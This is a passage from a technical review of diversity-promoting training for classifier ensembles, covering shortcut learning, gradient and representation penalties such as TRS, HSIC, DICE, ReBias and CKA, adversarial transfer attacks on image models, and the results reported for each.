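*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, which trains several classifiers on a shared network and minimises the mutual information between their predictions on unlabelled images. Lee and colleagues object to rewarding disagreement itself, because a model that always gives the opposite of another's answer uses the same features. A second term keeps each classifier's share of "bird" predictions close to an expected value, so that no classifier can give every image the same label.

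The two losses suit different collections of images. If sky and shape disagree in every unlabelled photograph, a shape detector always contradicts a sky detector. D-BAT rewards this fully, but DivDis penalises it because each detector's answer can be worked out from the other's. If sky and shape disagree in half of the photographs, the two detectors' answers are independent, which is ideal for DivDis. D-BAT's loss is then lower for a model that also contradicts the sky detector on the other half, where the sky detector is right.

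Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, proved this pattern for linear classifiers in a plane and confirmed it on images that pair digits with cars or trucks. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the mixture was not the best one for the method. Both methods dropped to chance as digits and vehicles came to coincide perfectly in the unlabelled images, as they do in the training data. A manifold learned from such images would not help, for the same reason.

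Benoit and colleagues also found that the choice of network mattered. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds and on everyday objects in different visual styles, the second-best pretrained model was 10 to 20 points less accurate than the best. The best choice also depends on the unlabelled images. With one set of these images, D-BAT reached 89.2% accuracy using a fully connected network and 56.7% using a ResNet-18. With the same training data but a different set of unlabelled images, the fully connected network reached 55.4% and the ResNet-18 reached 77.0%.

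Increasing the number of members from two to five brought no meaningful improvement in these tests. On the bird photographs, D-BAT stayed at 57.1% throughout. Larger ensembles did better on the collages under the gradient penalty alone, but the bird photographs have only two main features to separate. Teney and colleagues expect both methods to do poorly on the four-block collages because both were originally used with only two members, though this is a prediction rather than a result.

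Benoit and colleagues state that methods based on disagreement outperform gradient penalties by a large margin when the shortcut is perfect or nearly perfect, but their own experiments compare only D-BAT and DivDis, so they don't settle the question. The gradient penalty's one clear advantage is that its basic form needs no unlabelled images. Adding the manifold constraint gives up much of that advantage, although the constraint uses the images only to find directions of variation and doesn't build in a particular rate of disagreement.

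Scimeca and colleagues used generated pictures in their experiments on colour and shape to avoid collecting extra images. Their method, DiffDiv, generates them with a diffusion model, which turns noise into images step by step, and the classifiers need only 3,000 of these images. This can work only if the model produces combinations absent from its training data, such as a heart in a colour that no training heart had. After very little training, the model produces many new combinations but poor images, while after a lot of training it reproduces the training data too faithfully to break the coincidence between colour and shape. The useful images come from an intermediate amount of training, which Scimeca and colleagues suggest finding by tracking the ensemble's diversity and validation accuracy together.

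Generated images partly substituted for real ones. On photographs of faces where ethnicity, age and gender all predicted the label, every ordinary network relied on ethnicity. When networks were rewarded for disagreeing on real images in which the three attributes did not always occur together, between 62% and 94% still relied on ethnicity, depending on how the reward measured disagreement. With generated images, the range was 77% to 98%. The members' average accuracy on ordinary validation images also fell, from 92% to between 76% and 84%.

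## Gradient diversity for adversarial robustness and uncertainty

In most of the experiments so far, the members were small networks or classifiers on frozen features. Researchers have also trained full convolutional networks to have different input gradients, to resist deliberate attacks and to estimate how much to trust a prediction. Neither purpose requires separating a shortcut from the intended feature.

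### Attacks made on a substitute model

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model makes a mistake. It transfers if it also causes a mistake in another model, one that the attacker did not use to create it.

In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to a model's weights trains a surrogate on the same kind of data and uses adversarial examples made for the surrogate to fool the model. To prevent this, Kariyappa and Qureshi use the gradient alignment loss, which is the smooth approximation to the largest pairwise cosine given earlier. They apply it to the input gradients of the members' classification losses, because an attacker moves the image along these gradients. The ideal cosine of $-1$ for every pair is possible only with two members. If $M$ gradients are scaled to unit length, their sum has squared length $M + M(M-1)\bar c$, where $\bar c$ is the mean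 pairwise cosine. This cannot be negative, so $\bar c$ is at least $-1/(M-1)$, or $-0.25$ for the five members they used.

They attacked each ensemble with examples made on a separately trained surrogate ensemble of the same design. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an iterative attack with momentum, one of the most effective attacks. It could change each pixel by up to 0.03 or 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

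| Members | Gradient penalty | Unaltered images | Change of 0.03 | Change of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional networks | No | 85.1 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| | Yes | 82.4 | 35.0 | 7.5 |
| ResNet-20 | No | 88.9 | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| | Yes | 84.0 | 50.0 | 11.7 |
| Mixed architectures | No | 89.7 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| | Yes | 88.2 | 42.4 | 7.1 |

The penalty helped greatly against the smaller change but hardly at all against the larger one. Some of the gain may come from noisy copies of the images, which Kariyappa and Qureshi describe adding only for the penalised ensembles. Training on adversarial examples made from a fixed, pretrained network worked better than the penalty, giving 59.9% to 66.9% accuracy at the smaller change. Combining the two methods gave 66.9% to 74.1%.

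These tests did not include white-box attacks, in which the attacker uses the ensemble's own gradients. Orthogonality offers limited protection against them. If $M$ members have orthogonal loss gradients of length 1, a small step of length $\varepsilon$ along their sum raises every member's loss by $\varepsilon/\sqrt M$. For two members, that is 71% of the increase from a step of the same length aimed at one member alone.

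### Why the models must also be smooth

Two models can have orthogonal gradients at every training example and still respond alike to slightly larger changes. With $x_1$ the sky and $x_2$ the shape, let

$$f(x) = x_1, \qquad g(x) = x_1 - \frac{\sin(20\pi x_1)}{20\pi} + 0.01\,x_2.$$

At $x_1 = \pm1$ the gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,0.01)$, so their squared cosine is zero. But both models detect the sky, and lowering $x_1$ from 1 to 0.9 lowers both outputs by exactly 0.1. The second model's gradient changes direction so quickly that its direction at the training example doesn't predict how the model behaves a short distance away.

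*TRS* (2021), named after its method, the transferability-reduced smooth ensemble, turns this into a bound. Call a model $\beta$-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. Suppose an attack of length at most $\varepsilon$ tries to make two $\beta$-smooth models give the same chosen wrong label. The probability that both models label the original correctly and both give the wrong label afterwards is at most

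$$\frac{\xi_f+\xi_g}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2},$$

provided the denominator is positive. Here $\xi_f$ and $\xi_g$ are the models' average losses on unaltered data, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss either model has for the wrong label before the attack, $B$ is a limit on the length of the loss gradients, and $S$ is the highest cosine between the two models' loss gradients at any input. In words, transfer is unlikely when both models fit the data well, the attack is small, and the gradients are short, dissimilar and slow to change.

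The square root comes from the angle $\theta$ between the two models' gradients. Any attack direction is at least $\theta/2$ away from the direction that lowers the wrong label's loss fastest for one of the models. To first order, the attack can therefore lower that model's loss by at most $\varepsilon B\cos(\theta/2)=\varepsilon B\sqrt{(1+\cos\theta)/2}$ and the other model's by at most $\varepsilon B$. Curvature can add up to $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$ to each decrease.

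With invented values of $\xi_f=\xi_g=0.05$, $\ell_{\min}=4$ and $\varepsilon B=1$, the bound is:

| Highest cosine $S$ | $\beta\varepsilon^2=0.5$ | $\beta\varepsilon^2=1.5$ | $\beta\varepsilon^2=2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (aligned) | 6.7% | 20.0% | No bound |
| 0 (orthogonal) | 5.6% | 12.6% | No bound |

Going from aligned to orthogonal gradients reduces the factor after $\varepsilon B$ only from 2 to 1.71, so smoothness matters more than orthogonality in this example. The bound is also hard to use as a guarantee, because $S$ covers all inputs, while a penalty controls the cosine only at the inputs where training computes it.

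A second theorem gives a lower bound on transfer that rises with gradient similarity and is tighter for smooth models, so gradient similarity predicts transfer better when models are smooth. In the extreme case of linear models, whose outputs have the same gradient everywhere, *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that transfer depends directly on how similar the models are.

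### Results with and without smoothing

For each pair of members, the TRS penalty is

$$\lambda_a\,|\cos(\nabla\ell_f,\nabla\ell_g)| + \lambda_b\max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le\delta}\big(\|\nabla\ell_f(\hat x)\|+\|\nabla\ell_g(\hat x)\|\big).$$

The absolute value, like the square in the squared cosine, avoids rewarding gradients that point in opposite directions. For the second term, training searches near each example for the point with the longest gradients and shortens them there. This limits $B$ directly but $\beta$ only indirectly, since a steep linear function has long gradients and $\beta=0$. The experiments therefore do not show how much of the benefit comes from smoothness and how much from shorter gradients.

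The table gives accuracy in per cent under a white-box attack of 50 gradient steps. The column headings give the largest change per pixel.

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.15 | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-10, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 1.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Gradient alignment loss | 4.1 | 0.6 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| Absolute cosine only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plus gradient length at the example | 73.4 | 30.2 | 15.7 | 0.5 |
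| Plus largest gradient length nearby (TRS) | 93.0 | 85.1 | 50.5 | 15.1 |

Without smoothing, orthogonality gave no protection, but a weaker test would have hidden this. Under a single-step gradient attack on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 0.02, the ensemble trained only for orthogonality kept 56.1% accuracy, compared with 44.2% for the full method. Evaluations of such ensembles should therefore use attacks with many steps. In separate ablations, both parts of the penalty mattered, and smoothing contributed slightly more.

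### How the defences held up

The gradient alignment loss had looked strong against transferred attacks, but its accuracy in the table above is close to zero, and attacks still transferred readily between its members. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already argued in *DVERGE* that differences in gradient direction correspond poorly to differences in vulnerability. Their method instead alters an image so that one member's hidden activations resemble those for another image, then trains the other members to give the altered image its original label. In the TRS tests, DVERGE reached 37.1% and 10.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above the gradient alignment loss but below TRS.

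TRS has had mixed results in later tests. *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) trained ensembles of three networks with TRS's default settings and attacked them with adversarial examples made on surrogate models. Under attack, ResNet-18 ensembles trained with TRS had 30.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 30.3% for ordinary ensembles, but 12.3% on CIFAR-100, against 15.2%. With another architecture, DLA, TRS raised accuracy by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.7 on CIFAR-100. The figures with and without TRS come from separate experiments, so the half-point difference for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 means little.

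In the same paper, smoothing the networks by limiting how strongly each layer can amplify its input made them individually more robust, but a larger share of the successful attacks on one member then fooled the others. The ensemble can still improve because fewer attacks succeed in the first place. For example, if attacks on one model succeed on 90% of images and half of them transfer to a second, 45% of images fool both. If smoothing cuts the success rate to 40% but raises transfer to 80%, only 32% fool both. In the experiments, the limit raised the accuracy of ordinary ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10 from 30.3% to 35.2%. Adding a penalty on overlap between the directions that the members' corresponding layers amplify most raised it to 36.3%.

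In another of their tests, adding members helped far more with this penalty. Ensembles trained with it rose from 32.2% accuracy with three members to 45.1% with nine, while ordinary training gave 16.1% for a single network and only 17.0% for nine. The choice of diversity loss mattered less in *Two is Better than One* (2025), which combines compact networks into a defence. Replacing a gradient-based loss with any of three alternatives changed its results by about two points at most.

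### Members as particles

Spreading members out can also help an ensemble show when it is unsure, because disagreement between members can serve as a warning. *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles*, by Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, treats each member's weights $\theta_i$ as a particle, one sample from the distribution of models that are plausible given the data $D$. A training step is

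$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\left(\nabla_{\theta_i}\log p(\theta_i\mid D) - \frac{\sum_j\nabla_{\theta_i}k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}{\sum_j k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}\right).$$

The first term in the brackets improves the fit. The second is the repulsion, which moves a member away from others that the kernel $k$ rates as similar. For each training example, let $s_i$ be the gradient of member $i$'s output for the correct class, divided by its length. The kernel is the average over examples of

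$$\exp\left(-\frac{q_{ij}}{2h}\right), \qquad q_{ij}=\sum_d w_d\,\big(u_d\cdot(s_i-s_j)\big)^2,$$

where the $u_d$ are perpendicular directions in input space. The weight $w_d$ is one over the squared length scale for direction $d$, so a shorter length scale means stronger repulsion in that direction. If all weights are 1, $q_{ij}$ equals $2-2\cos(s_i,s_j)$, and opposed gradients count as more different than orthogonal ones, unlike under the squared cosine.

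The bandwidth $h$ is the median of $q_{ij}$ over pairs, divided by $2\ln M$. A pair at the median distance then always has similarity $1/M$, so the repulsion adapts as the gradients spread out. The pseudocode in the paper gives $1/M^2$ instead, and this difference is worth checking before reimplementing the method.

Trinh and colleagues tried equal weights and weights from PCA, where $u_d$ is a principal direction and $w_d$ is the variance of the training images along it. The PCA weights push members apart mainly in directions where real images vary a lot. Members also come to rely more on those directions, because a gradient of fixed length can grow in one direction only by shrinking in others.

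The table gives accuracy in per cent for ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks, averaged over five runs. The corrupted test sets contain images damaged by 19 kinds of noise, blur and other corruption at five levels of severity.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds only | 96.3 | 78.1 | 81.8 | 54.3 |
| Repulsion between predictions | 95.8 | 77.1 | 80.1 | 51.9 |
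| Squared-cosine penalty | 96.4 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 54.4 |
| Gradient repulsion, equal weights | 96.3 | 78.0 | 82.1 | 54.1 |
| Gradient repulsion, PCA weights | 96.1 | 80.5 | 81.4 | 56.1 |
| Gradient repulsion, mixture of both weights | 96.4 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 55.3 |

The squared-cosine penalty neither helped nor hurt on these photographs. Gradient repulsion improved accuracy on corrupted images only when the weights included the PCA variances, so the gain depends on which directions the members use as well as how different they are. Giving an ordinary ensemble's first layer a similar preference for high-variance directions raised its accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 only from 78.1% to 78.7%, which suggests that the repulsion also contributes. The gain on corrupted TinyImageNet images was just 0.4 points, and the PCA weights reduced accuracy on low-contrast CIFAR-10 images.

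Training repelled networks takes about three times as long as training ordinary ones, at 101 seconds rather than 31 per pass through CIFAR-100, so a fair comparison gives the ordinary ensemble three times as many members. On corrupted images, ten repelled networks of another design, WideResNet, assigned at least as much probability to the correct labels as 30 ordinary ones. On clean images, ordinary ensembles of the same size did slightly better. Ordinary ensembles remain among the most widely used ways to estimate uncertainty, according to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), although physicists have applied other repulsive ensembles to tasks such as calibrating detector energies.

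### Three sky detectors under attack

Ensemble members that fail under different perturbations may still rely on the same feature. Suppose three bird classifiers each read a different patch of sky, with outputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, all equal to 1 for a blue sky. Their gradients are orthogonal and constant. To flip two of the three votes, an attacker must change two patches by more than 1 each, a Euclidean distance of more than $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, while flipping a single model takes a distance of just over 1. The ensemble is harder to attack than any of its members, but all three models miss a pigeon on pavement because they all rely on the sky.

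The same can happen with trained networks. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) counts how many different alterations of an image an attacker needs to fool a given share of a pool of models. The attacker needed more alterations for pools of MNIST classifiers with varied architectures and training than for pools that differed only in their starting weights, even though all the models had to use the digit, since an MNIST image contains nothing else.

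Repulsion with PCA weights can give no weight to the difference between a shortcut and the intended feature. As with the manifold constraint, the problem arises because the two-feature bird photographs do not vary along $(1,-1)$. The gradients of the sky detector, $(1,0)$, and the shape detector, $(0,1)$, differ by exactly this vector, so $q_{ij}=0$ and the kernel treats the two detectors as identical. Equal weights would give $q_{ij}=2$.

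None of the results in the tables above come from test images that separate a shortcut from the intended feature, although these images matter most for uncertainty. Three sky detectors would agree that the pigeon is not a bird, and a user who took their agreement as a sign of reliability would trust the wrong answer. A sky detector and a shape detector would disagree, which would at least give the user a reason to check the photograph.

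## Penalising statistical dependence between representations

Two sky detectors that use neighbouring patches have orthogonal input gradients, but their activations rise and fall together across photographs. Penalties on representations target this shared variation. To compute one, a training program runs the same batch of photographs through both members and measures the statistical dependence between their hidden activations.

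### Units without a fixed order

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) points out that hidden units in different networks have no natural correspondence. Suppose one member's first unit responds to sky and its second to shape, while another member has the same two units in the opposite order. A unit-by-unit comparison shows a large difference, although both members can compute the same function. Reordering a member's units could therefore be enough to satisfy a penalty on unit-by-unit similarity. In *DICE*, Rame and Cord (2021) tried to increase several such distances between members' features and found that accuracy fell.

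In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) compare two networks by first comparing examples within each one. Let $X$ be one network's activations, with a row for each example and a column for each unit, centred so that each column has mean zero. The matrix $XX^\top$ then contains the dot product of every pair of examples. Reordering the units or rotating the activation space doesn't change this matrix, and its dimensions don't depend on the network's width, so it can be compared directly with another network's matrix.

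Scores from canonical correlation analysis, an older method, stay the same under any invertible linear transformation of the activations, not just rotations. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this property gives the same score to all full-rank representations with at least as many units as examples. With 512 units and a batch of 256 images, a penalty based on such a measure would be constant, so training could not reduce it.

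### HSIC on four photographs

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) starts from two tables of similarities. A kernel $k$ scores how similar two examples are. Let $K_{ij}$ be the score for examples $i$ and $j$ in one member and $L_{ij}$ the score for the same two examples in the other. The usual estimate from $n$ examples is

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I-\tfrac1n\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top.$$

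Multiplying $L$ by $H$ on both sides subtracts its row and column means. The trace then multiplies the two tables entry by entry and sums the products, so HSIC is large when pairs of photographs with similar representations in one member also have similar representations in the other.

Take four photographs and a kernel that gives 1 for equal activations and 0 for different ones. Three pairs of units give these results, with the squared covariance (HSIC with the dot product as the kernel) for comparison:

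| First unit | Second unit | Squared covariance | HSIC, equality kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky: $1, 1, -1, -1$ | Sky: $1, 1, -1, -1$ | 1.78 | 0.44 |
| Sky: $1, 1, -1, -1$ | Shape: $1, -1, 1, -1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Position: $-1, 0, 0, 1$ | Off-centre: $1, 0, 0, 1$ | 0 | 0.33 |

In the last row, one unit records whether the bird is on the left, in the middle or on the right, and the other records whether it is off-centre. Half the entries of $L$ are ones, so centring turns ones into 0.5 and zeros into $-0.5$. All six ones in $K$ fall where $L$ also has a one, so the sum is $6\times0.5=3$. Dividing by $3^2$ gives 0.33.

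The covariance is zero because left and right cancel, even though the first unit completely determines the second. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation because it rules out every relationship, not only a linear one. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) penalises correlations between neurons, and a penalty of that kind would miss the dependence in this pair.

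For real-valued activations, the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, for which the true HSIC is zero only under independence. If the width $\sigma$ is tiny, each example resembles only itself, both tables become the identity matrix, and the estimate is $1/(n-1)$ regardless of the members' activations. If it is huge, all examples look alike and the estimate is zero. A common compromise is to set $\sigma$ to the median distance between examples. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, warn that small widths amplify noise. They used HSIC to detect whether a network had trained on a given set of images. On images of house numbers, their F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy, rose from 0.71 with 400 images to 0.93 with 2,000, and most training batches are smaller than either set.

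Dependence avoids some of the problems that defeated the squared cosine. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, proved that for Gaussian inputs with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, two linear models with weights $a$ and $b$ are independent exactly when

$$a^\top\Sigma\,b = 0.$$

In the plumage-and-light example, with both factors at variance 1, $\Sigma$ has rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The plumage model $(1,-1)$ and the light model $(0,1)$ give zero, although their gradients have a squared cosine of 0.5. Detectors for two patches of sky that always agree give a value above zero, so a dependence penalty penalises this duplication. But sky and shape also always agree in the two-feature training data, so it penalises a sky detector and a shape detector in the same way, even though the user wants that pair.

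### The bit that accurate members share

This problem affects every pair of accurate classifiers. A label that is "bird" half the time carries one bit of information. Two perfect classifiers both output the label, so each one's output reveals the other's and their mutual information is a full bit, whichever features they use. They can reduce it only by making mistakes. If both have the same accuracy and their errors are independent within each class, the numbers are:

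| Accuracy of each member | Mutual information | Mutual information given the label |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 0 |
| 95% | 0.55 bits | 0 |
| 90% | 0.32 bits | 0 |
| 80% | 0.10 bits | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

An unconditional penalty would be lower for the members in the bottom row, which guess. Conditioning on the label removes this conflict with accuracy, because the penalty then measures what one member's activations reveal about the other's among images with the same label, such as photographs of birds.

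The activations of two sky detectors usually vary together because skies come in different shades, and a pale sky lowers both. A sky detector and a shape detector can vary separately, since the shade of the sky is only weakly related to how clearly the wings show. Conditional dependence can therefore distinguish the duplicate pair from the useful one using only the training photographs, without needing images in which the shortcut fails.

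However, the conditional penalty needs features to vary within each class. If every bird had exactly the same blue behind it, a sky detector's activation would be constant among birds, and even two identical copies of the detector would have zero conditional dependence. The features also have to vary independently of each other. If clear skies make outlines sharper, the penalty will push a good shape detector away from a good sky detector.

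### DICE: a discriminator for pairs of features

Rame and Cord want members to predict the same thing for different reasons. Their method, DICE, penalises the conditional mutual information $I(Z_1;Z_2\mid Y)$ between two members' features $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ given the label $Y$. Calculating this directly is impractical for vectors with dozens of components, so they train an extra network, the discriminator, to estimate it:

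1. Take both members' features for one image. This is a real pair.
2. Take one member's features for that image and the other's for a different image of the same class. This is a mixed pair.
3. Train the discriminator to output the probability $w$ that a pair is real, given the features and the class.
4. Train the members to lower the average of $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$ over real pairs.

With equal numbers of real and mixed pairs, the optimal discriminator makes this average equal to the conditional mutual information. A real pair contributes $\ln4\approx1.39$ if the discriminator gives it a probability of 0.8 of being real, and zero if the probability is 0.5, which is chance. Suppose both members encode a lamp post in the background of one bird photograph. Other bird photographs have no lamp post, so the discriminator can use the match to identify the pair as real, and one member can lower the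 loss by no longer encoding the lamp post.

Each member also has a compression term, which pulls its features towards a learned average for the class. Training was unstable without this term. All pairs of members share one discriminator, and the penalty weight is divided by $M-1$ to keep each member's share of the penalty about the same as the ensemble grows.

On CIFAR-100, four ResNet-32 networks trained separately reached 77.4% accuracy, and DICE raised this to 77.9%. Five networks trained with DICE matched seven trained independently. An ablation used four members that shared their early layers:

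| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Independent members | 76.8% |
| Compression only | 77.0% |
| Compression and unconditional penalty | 77.3% |
| Compression and conditional penalty (DICE) | 77.5% |

Conditioning on the label added only 0.2 points, about the standard deviation between runs. The unconditional penalty did not severely reduce accuracy, presumably because its weight was small enough for the classification loss to outweigh it. At the same level of diversity, members trained with it were less accurate than those trained with DICE, as expected from the argument about the shared bit, but this affected the ensemble only slightly.

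These are ordinary test images, so the results don't show whether DICE makes members stop relying on a shortcut. Rame and Cord say that orthogonal gradients lower members' accuracy, but their main comparison does not include a gradient penalty.

### Independence from a deliberately simple model

In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024) train a simple model first, then train the final model with a penalty on the conditional mutual information between the two models given the label. The method, called CMID, assumes that the shortcut is simpler than the intended feature.

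A two-feature Gaussian example shows what the penalty does. Within each class, let the sky $x_s$ and the shape $x_c$ vary independently with standard deviations $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_c$. The simple model uses only $x_s$, and the final model computes $w_sx_s+w_cx_c$. Given the label, they share

$$I = \tfrac12\ln\left(1+\frac{w_s^2\sigma_s^2}{w_c^2\sigma_c^2}\right).$$

Limiting this to $\tfrac12\ln(1+c^2)$ requires

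$$\frac{|w_c|}{|w_s|}\ge\frac{\sigma_s}{c\,\sigma_c}.$$

With $\sigma_s=0.5$, $\sigma_c=1.5$ and $c=0.01$, the weight on shape must be at least 33 times the weight on sky. If the sky did not vary within a class, $\sigma_s$ would be zero and the limit would have no effect.

The simple model has to be good at detecting the shortcut and bad at detecting everything else. Vasudeva and colleagues tested a shallow convolutional network for this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, by training it on each feature separately. It reached 78.4% accuracy on backgrounds but only 60.4% on bird types. It also worked better as the simple model in CMID than a linear model, which could not recognise the backgrounds, or pretrained ResNets, which could also learn about the birds.

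The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst-classified group, such as water birds on land. JTT ("just train twice") retrains a network with extra weight on the examples a first network got wrong.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Ordinary training | JTT | CMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 72.6 | 86.7 | 84.3 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 47.2 | 81.1 | 75.3 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Words such as "not" | 67.9 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
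| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mentions of demographic groups | 57.4 | 69.3 | 74.8 |

CMID beat ordinary training on all four datasets, but JTT beat CMID on three of them. Both methods used validation data with group labels to choose among models, so someone had to know the shortcut by that stage. CMID also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.3% to 88.6%.

Vasudeva and colleagues consider the result on CelebA weak and attribute it to both features being simple. A shallow network reached 88.3% on gender and 84.3% on hair colour, so a model that avoids simple features may also avoid the useful one.

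CMID has an advantage over JTT when the shortcut predicts the label perfectly. On synthetic data with one linear and one slab coordinate, both fully predictive, the first network makes no mistakes, so JTT has no errors to reweight. CMID still learned a decision boundary using both coordinates. Its penalty uses predicted probabilities, which can vary within a class even when every thresholded prediction is correct.

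### ReBias: a model that can see only small patches

Bahng and colleagues build their assumption into the architecture of the second model. To discourage a classifier $f$ from relying on texture, they pair it with a network $g$ that can respond only to small patches of the image. Their method, ReBias, solves

$$\min_f\Big\{\ell(f)+\lambda\max_g\big(\text{HSIC}(f,g)-\lambda_g\,\ell(g)\big)\Big\},$$

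where $\ell$ is the classification loss. Training alternates between the two networks. A step for $g$ makes it better at predicting the label and more dependent on $f$, so it moves towards whatever $f$ is using that small patches can reveal. A step for $f$ keeps its predictions accurate and reduces the dependence.

The HSIC here compares the networks' pooled feature maps and does not condition on the label. Bahng and colleagues use a version of the estimator that leaves out each example's similarity with itself. This removes the bias that makes the usual estimate positive even for independent variables, but the estimate from a single batch can be negative. The estimator requires at least four examples.

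ReBias was tested on digits with coloured backgrounds, where each digit usually had its own colour in training. The table shows percentage accuracy on test images with random colours, where guessing gives 10%. RUBi, a competing method, reweights the training examples according to a biased model's predictions.

| Training digits with their usual colour | Ordinary training | RUBi | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|
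| 99.9% | 10.4 | 13.7 | 22.7 |
| 99.7% | 33.4 | 43.0 | 64.2 |
| 99.5% | 72.1 | 90.4 | 76.0 |
| 99.0% | 89.1 | 93.6 | 88.1 |

ReBias helped most when exceptions were rare, and it slightly reduced accuracy when they made up 1% of the data. Accuracy on images with the usual colours stayed at 100%, so the unconditional penalty did not stop the network from fitting the training distribution. Even the hardest setting contained one exception in every thousand images, so these results don't cover the case where the shortcut has no exceptions.

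On a nine-class version of ImageNet, accuracy across unusual combinations of texture and class rose from 88.8% to 90.5%. For recognising actions in videos, $g$ was a single-frame network, so it could not detect motion. Accuracy on videos of mime artists, who perform the actions without the usual objects or scenery, rose from 18.9% to 22.4% across ten classes. *RC2020 Report* (2021), a reproduction study of ReBias and its competitors, reports averages over three runs only for cases where training converged, which suggests that convergence was not guaranteed.

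The user doesn't have to label the shortcut in any image, but must know what kind of model can detect it. Bahng and colleagues state that the limited models must be able to capture the shortcut but must not capture the intended feature. Small patches are a good choice if the shortcut is a blue sky and the intended feature is a bird's outline, but not if the task is to distinguish two species that differ only in plumage, because the penalty would then discourage the intended feature.

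### CKA as a training penalty

HSIC depends on scale. With a dot-product kernel, halving one member's activations cuts it to a quarter, and the next layer can double its weights to compensate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Soft-Margin Softmax Loss for Image Classification*, met this problem in an early use of HSIC for diversity between classifiers and normalised the classifiers' weights to avoid it. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead normalises the measure itself:

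$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}, \qquad \text{CKA}_{\text{linear}} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

In the linear version from Kornblith and colleagues, $X$ and $Y$ hold the two members' centred activations with one row per example, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

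Yunis used linear CKA as a penalty. His thesis also puts examples in rows, but it prints the formula with $XY^\top$, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ instead of $X^\top Y$, $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$. On the four photographs from the HSIC example, let one member have the units (2 × sky, shape) and the other (shape, 2 × sky). The standard formula gives 1, as it should for two members that differ only in the order of their units. The printed version gives 0.47, so a member could lower the penalty by reordering its units.

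Yunis trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. He penalised each new network's CKA with an earlier one, averaged over several middle layers. He picked the earlier network at random for each batch, because storing the activations of all of them would have taken too much memory. To test the ensemble, he trained a linear classifier on its features to classify CIFAR-100 images.

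| Source of the features | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Ensemble with different seeds only | 29.8% |
| Ensemble with CKA penalty | 35.7% |

The gain of 5.9 points is large compared with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 points, but it is the best result over several choices of layers and penalty strength, settings that the ordinary ensemble does not have. The penalty also made the gradients of the members' classification losses less alike, which suggests that it changed more than how the activations were arranged. On language models, the penalty brought no gain and left those gradients as similar as before.

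A linear classifier trained on new labels can pick out any useful information in the combined features, so this test measures how much the ensemble has learned rather than what each member relies on. For example, a member could learn to represent wings and still base its prediction on the sky.

CKA can also fall without any change in what a member uses. Suppose two members each have one sky unit, and the second gains another unit that responds to brightness, varies independently of the sky and has activations ten times as large. The next layer gives this unit zero weight. Both members still predict from the sky alone, but their linear CKA drops from 1 to about 0.01 because the brightness unit dominates the second member's similarities between inputs. Linear HSIC would not change here, but shrinking the activations can lower it. Also measuring dependence between the members' outputs would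 help show that the brightness unit is unused.

### Costs and batch sizes

| | Gradient penalty | HSIC or CKA | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Second derivatives through each member | Similarity tables for each batch | A discriminator trained alongside the members |
| Examples needed at a time | One | A batch | A batch with several images per class |
| Knowledge of the label | Not needed | Needed only if the measure is conditional | Needed |
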